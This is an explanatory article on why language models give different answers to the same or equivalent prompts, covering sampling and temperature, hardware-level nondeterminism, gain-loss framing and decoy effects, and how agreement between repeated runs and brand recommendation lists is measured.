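# Response variability and framing effects in large language models

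## How a language model answers, and what a consistent answer would be

A large language model is a program that continues text. People now ask such programs whether to take a job, start a treatment or buy one product over another. A model may give different replies to the same question, which is called response variability. Its replies may also shift in a consistent direction when a detail that should not matter to the decision changes, such as a stray number or the order of a list. This is a framing effect, in the broad sense of the term. A user who sees only one or two replies cannot tell response variability from a framing effect.

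In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether a person with $20,000 in savings should put $8,000 of it into a friend's startup. One wording gave a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other gave a 40% chance that the investment would not lead to a positive outcome. In a hypothetical example of inconsistent answers, a model answers yes to the first wording, "uncertain" when the same words are pasted into a new conversation, and no to the second wording.

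The first two replies differ although the prompt was the same. For the third, the prompt was reworded, and the model answered no. Three replies are too few to tell whether the new wording caused that answer, because the model might also have answered no if given the original prompt a third time.

### One prompt, many possible answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token, and at zero the software always takes that token. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a reply that happens to open with the risks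 of startups is more likely to end in a no than one that opens with the 60%.

The model draws its answer to the startup question from a response distribution, the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to one fixed prompt, rather than retrieving a stored answer. Each run, meaning one independent request with no memory of earlier ones, shows a single draw, so a researcher can estimate the distribution by asking many times and counting the answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, sent every prompt in their study of risky choices ten times at temperature 1, and found that increasing this to 50 changed little of substance. If a model exposes its probabilities, researchers can use those instead. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared the probabilities that certain older models assigned to a few candidate answers, without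 having the models write one.

At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, and it mostly does. But hardware details can still change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Zhang and colleagues saw some disagreement between identical requests at this setting.

Conversational models answer directly, while reasoning models are trained to write a long working-out first. The working-out is sampled too, so two runs may take different routes and still arrive at the same recommendation. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and found that their choices fell into two clusters, one of reasoning models and one of conversational models. Among the leading commercial models, the first cluster included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations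 between models were above 0.8 within a cluster and typically 0.6 or lower across clusters. The reasoning models hardly reacted to the order of the options or to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while the conversational models reacted strongly to both.

The same model can be affected by framing in one task and not in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very steady in those gambles, but it changed its recommendation between the gain and loss wordings in about a third of the advice questions that Zhang and colleagues asked.

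### Noise, wording sensitivity and framing

The advice about the startup could change for three reasons. The first is random variation between runs. The second is wording sensitivity. Replacing "investing" with "putting money into" may shift the response distribution, but no one could have predicted the direction, and the next paraphrase may shift it back. The third is a framing effect, where the direction of the shift follows from the kind of change in wording. For example, loss wording might make models more cautious about startups, treatments and lawsuits alike.

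Random variation and framing are independent of each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the only possible answers are yes and no.

| Invented model | Yes under gain wording | Yes under loss wording | Two runs of one wording disagree | A gain run and a loss run disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 40% on average | 56% |

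Model A is noisy but unbiased. Someone who asked it once in each wording would get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and might well report a framing effect where none exists. Model B would score perfectly on any test of repeatability, but its advice depends entirely on how the user phrased the odds. Model C is both noisy and biased, and the difference between its last two columns is the evidence of bias.

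Ge and colleagues score decisiveness and consistency separately. They measure decisiveness as the average share of the more common answer, so A scores 0.7 and B scores 1. They measure order consistency as one minus the average gap in choice rates when two options swap places. Applying the same calculation to changes in wording gives A a consistency of 1 and B a consistency of 0. C is as decisive as A, at 0.7, but its consistency is only 0.6, a difference that repeating a single prompt would not reveal, however many times it was run.

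Real models tend to behave like C, but with less noise. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their test three times per prompt with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs of the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while a gain run and a loss run disagreed in 34.3%. Chance cannot explain most of that gap. Across all seven models, the most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up well under 1% of the comparisons, so it was unusual for the person with the startup to see both.

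Wording sensitivity is harder to identify because it amounts to the lack of a pattern. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined paraphrases of the instructions researchers give models for grading text. It coded 50 prompts on six features, including length, syntax and choice of verb, and tested whether any feature was associated with better agreement between the models' grades. None did better than a random grouping of the prompts. This evidence is indirect because the study measured agreement between models, not the direction in which any single grade moved, but it doesn't suggest that any phrasing is reliably good.

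Paraphrases can provide a baseline for measuring framing effects. *Framing Matters* (2026) measures how often a decision flips when the wording changes but the frame stays the same, and counts a framing effect only if it flips decisions more often than that. Across six model families, stories colored by particular values exceeded this baseline by an average of 21 percentage points, and changing the period of time described exceeded it by 9. More vivid narration did not exceed it, though it might have looked like a bias if the baseline had been only repeated runs of the same prompt.

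In practice the two also mix. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered models a safe option and a gamble, running each prompt 30 times. Loss wording cut the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points in all six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking step switched off. The size of the gap varied between the original text and two paraphrases, by 7 points in one model and by as much as 50 in another. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but an estimate of its size from a single phrasing is much less so.

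### When a shift is a mistake

The standard for calling a shift an error comes from the theory of rational choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call it invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They consider two descriptions equivalent if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of the same problem. Many critics have challenged other axioms of the theory, but according to Tversky and Kahneman, every theorist accepts invariance.

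A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the natural standard of consistency is that equivalent prompts should produce the same response distribution. Model A meets this standard, even though its individual answers vary. Reordering a list should not change the distribution, since the options stay the same. Neither should putting a number before a request for an estimate, provided the number carries no information.

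That proviso leaves the most room for argument. "A 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" are exact complements, so it is hard to defend an answer that shifts between them. Other pairs are less closely matched. Chandramouli and Gernand note that a sentence about 200 people being saved mentions only the survivors, while its counterpart states outright that 400 will die. A careful reader might not take the two to mean quite the same thing.

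A second norm, regularity, covers the menu of options. Adding an option must not raise the chance of choosing one that was already there. If x belongs to a set A, and A is part of a larger set B, then

Pr(x chosen from A) ≥ Pr(x chosen from B).

For a consistent chooser, adding a new option can make x less likely to be chosen or leave its chances unchanged, but it cannot make x more likely to be chosen. Itzhak and colleagues explain that no fixed ranking fits both picking A from {A, B} and picking B from {A, B, C}. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, repeat two reasonable exceptions from earlier work. A woman in a small town may lose interest in a hat when the shop has a second one just like it, because a neighbour could buy the duplicate, and she then becomes more likely to buy a different hat. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish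 may order it after all once a more expensive one is added to the menu. In both cases the chooser cares about which other options are available. When a model recommends a television, such reasons apply only if the user has supplied them.

Both norms allow randomness. If two products are equally good for the user, a model that recommends each half the time does no harm. But equal quality does not justify a systematic shift toward one product. If a badge on one listing changes the split from 50/50 to 90/10, the buyer may lose nothing, but the other seller loses most of its sales because of the badge.

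Consistent answers across paraphrases are desirable in medical advice, but brainstorming needs variety, and models may vary too little there. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 30 open-ended prompts, wrote four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 responses per version from 42 models at temperature 1. Answers to a paraphrase were almost as similar to answers to the original prompt as those were to one another, with a difference of 0.04 on the similarity score.

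Consistent advice can also be bad. A model that told everyone to put their savings into friends' startups would satisfy invariance. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own measure, and add that some variation may be justified when the user has left out preferences or circumstances that matter. Most of their scenarios have no correct answer, but the test can show that two people with the same odds got different advice, which gives at least one of them reason to object.

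### The human experiments behind the tests

Most of the designs that researchers now use on models come from three findings about people. The first was anchoring, reported in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

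Gain-loss framing is the narrower sense of framing, in which the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which described a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. They chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 22% chose the certain option.

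Expertise does not obviously protect people from framing effects. "Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions" (1986) describes a study in which physicians and clinic patients chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Presenting the outcomes as survival or mortality figures influenced the physicians as much as the patients.

Huber and colleagues tested the effect of a decoy, an option worse in every respect than one existing option but not than the other. Suppose one six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and rates 50 for quality, and another costs $2.60 and rates 70. A third that costs $2.20 and rates 40 is worse than the first on both counts but cheaper than the second. In the experiment, which covered 153 business students and six kinds of product, respondents picked decoys about 2% of the time. Yet when a decoy was present, the option that beat it gained an average of 9.2 percentage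 points in share, which violates regularity.

Most of these results compare groups of people, each of whom answered once. The 72% reflects variation across individuals, whereas a model's response distribution reflects variation across runs of one system. Models are easier to test in one way, because a new run keeps no trace of the earlier one. A person who has read the "saved" version cannot then read the "die" version as if the problem were new.

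Researchers began giving language models classic psychology tasks in 2022, when Binz and Schulz (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (published in a journal the next year). They set the temperature to zero. On 12 well-known short scenarios, the model gave six correct answers and made six mistakes that people commonly make. After small edits to the tasks, its answers no longer resembled people's. In a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, GPT-3 chose the correct two when the cards were listed as A, K, 4, 7, but a wrong pair when they were listed as 4, 7, A, K.

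Sampling noise was excluded, so that failure was due to wording. Binz and Schulz suspected that the original scenarios, or close copies, had been in the training data, so they moved on to program-generated gambles and the pairs of problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used to expose biases in people. On these, GPT-3's choice probabilities showed three of the six human biases they looked for, including a shift between gain and loss wording.

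Later work used the same paired design on a larger scale. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 pairs of prompts covering 30 biases and tested 20 models on them. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models.

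## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Most of the variation that users notice comes from sampling. The probabilities behind each draw begin as scores, or logits, and the softmax formula converts them. If yᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance, and their scores differ by 1. At temperature 1, the leading token has a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. Halving the temperature doubles the gap in the exponent, so the probability becomes e²/(e² + 1), or 88%.

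| Temperature | Leading token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Temperature never changes which token is most probable. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw. Many services also offer top-k and top-p settings, which remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Neither has much effect on the choice between two likely tokens, since a typical top-p of 0.95 would keep both tokens in the 73/27 case.

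One early draw can redirect an answer, as in this invented example for the startup question. The model opens with either the upside or the risk, and the upside's score is higher by 1. At temperature 1, it opens with the upside 73% of the time. It then ends with "yes" 90% of the time after the upside and 20% of the time after the risk. The overall chance of a yes is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or 71%, and two runs give opposite advice 41% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the likelier option in each draw becomes even likelier, so the chance of a yes rises to 88% and two runs disagree 22% of the time. At temperature zero, the answer is always yes.

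### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

In practice, answers still vary somewhat at temperature zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in five models, now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. They ran each model ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed (the starting number for the software's random draws). On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst runs.

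Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation, because outside companies hosted all five models. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own graphics processors (GPUs), without the usual optimisations for speed, its output was the same every time. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained further on their own tasks also varied less than the standard one, and they supposed that no other customer's requests were running on it. Both results suggested that the variation came from the way servers process many users' requests together.

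The explanation starts with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 1000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

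Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation, which attributes the change to the varying order in which a GPU's many parallel cores finish their work. The paper points out that a GPU can multiply the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times and get the same result each time. The calculations that produce a model's next-token scores normally avoid operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

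Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batch size instead. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, without passing text between them. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding. The same set of requests would always produce the same outputs, but a user sends only one of them and cannot know how busy the server is.

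To see how much this matters, the company asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight conversational model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They then split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, but from that point on the model was continuing two different texts.

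The remedy was to rewrite the three kinds of calculation that involve long sums so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generating text took longer. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, had adopted the method.

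### Near-ties and long answers

A tiny rounding difference changes the output only if two tokens have almost the same probability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, using the same prompt and a temperature of zero. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have".

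Yuan and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They also compared number formats, including the common BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits, and FP32, which uses 32. BF16 uses 7 of its bits for the binary digits after the leading 1, while FP32 uses 23. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, over 90% of the answers to one set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32.

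Texts that diverged often reached the same solution. On that set of problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was only about 1 percentage point under BF16. It was 9 points on a harder competition test, but that test has just 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conversational model of similar size, varied by less than 2 points on the same test. Reasoning models write much longer texts, so near-ties have more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' top two tokens were often very close in probability. The models tested were small ones from 2025, and the result may not hold for the largest models.

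FP32 reduces rounding errors, so it helps even when the hardware changes, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Batch-invariant software completely removes the effect of server load, but a different type of GPU may still round differently.

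In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to possible tokens before one is chosen. They ran four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on four kinds of GPU. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other, randomly selected questions. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. For roughly 90% of the tokens they tracked, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart, and for about 1% the gap reached 5%.

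The softmax formula explains this pattern. With two tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If the tokens are level, a change of 0.1 moves the probability from 50% to 52.5%. If one leads by 5, the same change moves it from 99.33% to 99.39%. Fu and colleagues checked that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference arises in the conversion to probabilities. Models ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters also showed similar variation.

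Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed the accompanying questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared set-ups with different numbers of GPUs. Researchers cannot infer a safe batch size from either result.

Rounding noise can also change individual draws at temperatures above zero. Fu and colleagues suggest that its effect there is substantial, but it adds little to the disagreement that sampling already causes. If two answers are equally likely, two draws disagree half the time. If server load raises the probability of one answer to 55% for one of the draws, they still disagree half the time. The noise would be a bigger problem for an experiment that sent all its gain wordings at a busy hour and all its loss wordings at a quiet one, because a difference in load could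 then look like an effect of wording. Mixing the two kinds of request avoids this.

The p(1 − p) rule applies to any small shift in scores, including one caused by wording. Both random variation and framing effects should therefore be easiest to find on questions where the model is nearly undecided.

### Changes to the model or to the prompt

So far the model and its input have stayed the same. In everyday use, either can change without the user noticing.

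The same model name may refer to different models over time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that providers may replace the model behind a name without announcing it. Some names simply redirect to another model. OpenAI, for example, routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to gpt-5.6-sol. Specifying an exact version helps until the company withdraws it, and OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several models in the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 families. Once a model is shut down, nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on it.

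Identical requests may also go to different hosts or models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting models, removes certain settings when a host does not support them, and a request can fall back to another model. GPT-5.6's "pro" setting, which makes the model reason in several passes before it answers, works only through OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. The same request can therefore get more or less reasoning depending on which host handles it.

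Default settings also differ between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. A developer who changes only the model's name also changes the amount of reasoning, and gets no error message. Developers can also choose to have a different Claude model answer requests that Fable 5.2's safety filters decline, so two similar questions might get answers from different models.

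Chat applications add text that users don't see. The company's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, come before the user's question, and the application may add the date, notes from earlier conversations or passages from a web search. Two people who type the same words about the startup may therefore send the model different prompts. If one of them has mentioned being in debt, a more cautious answer could be better advice for that person. If a search returned a news story about failed startups for only one of them, the answers may differ because the evidence did. These differences come from changes in the model's input, so they aren't nondeterminism in the strict sense, but a user who sees only the typed question can't tell them apart from chance.

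### Who can control what

How much control someone has depends mostly on how they access the model. Developers and most researchers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a company's servers.

| Cause | In a chat application | Through an API | On one's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No control | Temperature, on some models | Full control |
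| Rounding and batch size | No control | Usually none | Batch-invariant software or FP32 |
| Model version | A menu at most | An exact version, until the company withdraws it | A saved copy of the weights |
| Routing and fallback | No control | One fixed host, with fallback off | Does not arise |
| System prompt, memory and search | Memory and search, in some applications | The developer's own instructions and tools | Full control |

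Developers have less control over temperature in recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature setting from requests unless they have switched reasoning off, which they can do in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic likewise tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error.

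According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature it receives. An old script that sets the temperature to zero would still run without raising an error, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that sampling was off.

Under OpenAI's restriction, developers also can no longer request token probabilities while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. For these models, they can estimate the response distribution only by running the same prompt repeatedly.

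Such runs can still show that an overall result is stable. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 three times to write the same set of 258 test cases for small software designs, again without being able to set the temperature. About 96% were valid each time, although the test cases could differ. That is reassuring for someone who needs a batch of usable tests, but it is weaker evidence for someone who asks for advice once, because it doesn't measure how often recommendations change between runs.

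### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism in inference, the process of running a trained model to get an answer, as a bug that engineers should fix. Exact repetition lets a programmer recreate a failure and check whether a repair worked. An auditor who wants to know why a model advised against a treatment can reproduce the answer and study it, if the company has kept the model and the full prompt.

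Training provides another argument for determinism. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest methods assume that the model producing the answers is the same one being adjusted, which is not quite true if the answer-generating software and the training software round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the arithmetic matched exactly, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

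Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model is a distribution over possible answers, and that showing one fixed answer per prompt conceals the rest. They report that single deterministic runs underestimated how capable models were and how easily they failed when researchers reworded the instructions. Reasoning also suffered, because one way to improve accuracy is to sample several solutions and take the most common result, which doesn't help if every solution is the same.

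Safety is the most persuasive reason to test a model with sampled answers when the product samples its answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers to some prompt at temperature 1. Repeated tests at temperature zero may never reveal this, but 100 sampled runs would have a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, and 300 runs would have a 95% chance.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, where every output is identical, from two looser goals. Distributional reproducibility requires the same answers to appear with the same frequencies, and semantic stability requires only that the meaning stay the same. The Feynman completions were not bitwise deterministic, since they diverged at the 103rd token, but they were still consistent about where he was born. Joshi and colleagues want developers to aim for the looser goals, though they accept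 that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits.

Much of the dispute comes from treating the choice of whether to sample and the choice of whether to use batch-invariant software as one. The critics' definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling, but batch-invariant software allows it. A researcher using such software can run a prompt at temperature 1 with a thousand different random seeds, get varied answers, and later reproduce every one. The critics' objection applies to drawing conclusions from a single run at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues, who want reproducible results, also recommend sampling many runs and reporting error bars where computing power allows. The main remaining objection to batch-invariant software is that it runs more slowly.

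Removing random variation between runs does not reduce framing effects. The hypothetical model B gave the same advice every time it received the same wording, but reversed that advice when the wording changed.

Temperature zero can also misrepresent the size of a framing effect. Suppose the score for "yes" is 0.1 above the score for "no" under gain wording and 0.1 below it under loss wording. At temperature 1, the chance of a yes falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, but at temperature zero it falls from 100% to 0%. Now suppose the score for "yes" is 2 above the score for "no" under gain wording and 1 above it under loss wording. At temperature 1, the chance of a yes falls from 88% to 73%, but at temperature zero the answer is yes both times. A researcher who ran each wording once at temperature zero would record a complete reversal in the first case and no effect in the second, even though the second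 shift is larger.

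## How often repeated answers agree, and how agreement is measured

Two replies to the same prompt can agree in one respect and differ in another. The replies about Richard Feynman that Thinking Machines Lab collected, for example, varied in wording but gave the same birthplace. Repeat agreement is how often separate runs of an identical prompt give the same answer, so it depends on what counts as the same. The usual measures are ordered roughly from strict to loose, except the last, which also requires the answers to be correct.

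| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Replies that match character for character | Rewording that leaves the answer unchanged |
| Identical final answer | Replies that end in the same choice, such as "no" or "B" | Differences in reasons, caveats and strength of advice |
| Pairwise agreement | The share of all pairs of runs with the same final answer | How many different answers there were |
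| List overlap (Jaccard) | Items on both lists, divided by items on either | The order of the items, and which ones keep coming back |
| Entropy over meanings | How widely replies spread across different meanings | Which meaning is the common one, and whether it is right |
| Success on all of k tries | Cases where k runs are all correct | Any question without a known answer |

Pairwise agreement follows directly from the response distribution. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent runs both give that answer with probability pᵢ². The chance that they match on any answer is the sum of these squares:

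Pr(match) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

With a 70/30 split between yes and no, two answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is why two runs of the invented model A disagreed 42% of the time. The same sum of squares gives the chance that two whole texts match word for word. The sum can't exceed the largest single share, and the most common Feynman text made up 7.8% of the total, so two Feynman texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

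A Jaccard score can look low even when two lists share most of their items. Two five-item lists with three items in common contain seven different items between them, so they score 3/7, or 0.43, even though each list shares 60% of its items with the other. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard score of J means that 2J/(1 + J) of each list's items are shared, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to two-thirds.

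Entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, suits open-ended replies. A person or another model sorts the replies into groups that mean the same thing, and the score is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the replies. The score is 0 bits if all the replies mean the same thing and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. It also depends on how finely the replies are sorted. The Feynman texts score 0.07 bits for birthplace if "Queens, New York" and "New York City" count as different places, and 0 if they count as the same.

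### Why long lists almost never repeat

Lists of recommendations rarely repeat exactly because their wording, order and items can all vary. The lack of exact repeats reveals little about the advice, as two hypothetical shopping assistants illustrate. Each names five brands in random order. The first always includes the same three and picks the other two at random from ten more. The second picks all five at random from a set of seven.

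| Invented assistant | Same five brands again | Same five in the same order | Average Jaccard overlap | Share of answers that name each brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed brands, two of ten others | 1 in 45 | 1 in 5,400 | 0.53 | 100% for three brands, 20% for ten |
| Any five of seven brands | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,520 | 0.57 | 71% for all seven |

The first assistant has a completely stable core of brands and the second has none, yet the first repeats itself less often. Their Jaccard overlap is also nearly the same, so only the share of answers that name each brand shows the difference in their cores.

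In a study published in January 2026, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks brands in AI answers, found a similar pattern in real products. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, on subjects ranging from chef's knives and headphones to cancer hospitals. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs over November and December, and a less than 1 in 100 chance of ChatGPT or Google's AI returning the same list of brands. The same list in the same order came up about once in 1,000 runs.

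How often a given brand appeared was steadier. According to Search Engine Land's article on a follow-up that ran the 12 prompts 100 times each on ChatGPT, the earlier study found that a handful of brands in each category came up far more often than the rest. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reports that the leading brands appeared in over 90% of answers in narrow categories and 30 to 40% in crowded ones.

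Gumshoe earns money from tracking, so it benefits if at least some tracking is meaningful. Fishkin, by contrast, was "very skeptical" of AI rankings before the project, according to SparkToro. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that both men say they are not data scientists. The finding about exact repeats depends little on trusting the researchers, since arithmetic predicts it for almost any long list. The claim that a brand's share of answers is a sound measure deserves more caution.

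Hundreds of people ran the study's prompts, so differences in location, memory or account settings may have changed what the models received and added to the random variation. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how much answers vary between customers, but they probably overstate how much one customer's answers would vary.

### Overlap between runs and between companies

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, removed most of those differences. They sent 50 commercial prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the API, with web search on. They ran each prompt on each model 30 times within a day at low reasoning effort and 30 times at high. The average Jaccard overlap between the brand lists from two runs was 0.50 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.59 to 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the lists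 were equally long, two runs would share between two-thirds and three-quarters of their brands.

Some of the variation may have come from the search. The websites that GPT-5.4 mini retrieved overlapped by only 0.40 to 0.47 from run to run, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scoring may also have added variation. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, listed the brands recommended in every answer, and the researchers counted a brand only if both models had listed it. The two models' lists for the same answer overlapped by only 0.65 to 0.67. Identical recommendations could therefore score well below 1 when the surrounding text changed, so the true overlap between runs may be higher than reported.

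A month later, the same team compared the two companies' models in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026). Across 215 commercial prompts, the OpenAI and Anthropic models' recommendations overlapped by 0.35, with almost the same result in each of four batches. The team's May study had found an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 between repeated runs, so the team concluded that changing company alters the list more than asking again does. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the June study compared one set of brands per company for each prompt, while the May study compared individual runs. But the May study also compared individual runs between the two companies on its own 50 prompts and found an overlap of 0.33, so the conclusion holds.

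The June paper describes its subject as ChatGPT and Claude, but the team tested models through the API rather than the chat applications. All four authors work at Unusual, a company that works on how AI presents brands, and they use the results to criticise the tracking tools that other companies sell.

The models also seem to produce their lists differently. About half of the brands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended appeared in neither its search queries nor the results visible to the researchers, which suggests that they came from its training data. The share was 21 to 29% for GPT-5.4 mini. A brand whose reputation is good on old web pages but poor on new ones could therefore do better with one model than with the other.

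Measured agreement is higher when only the first choice is compared. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro, and found that for most types of query, all three put the same brand first 60 to 64% of the time. The rate fell to 42% when the user described a problem instead of asking about a product category. These figures are consistent with an overlap of 0.35, because three systems can agree on the market leader and then list entirely different alternatives.

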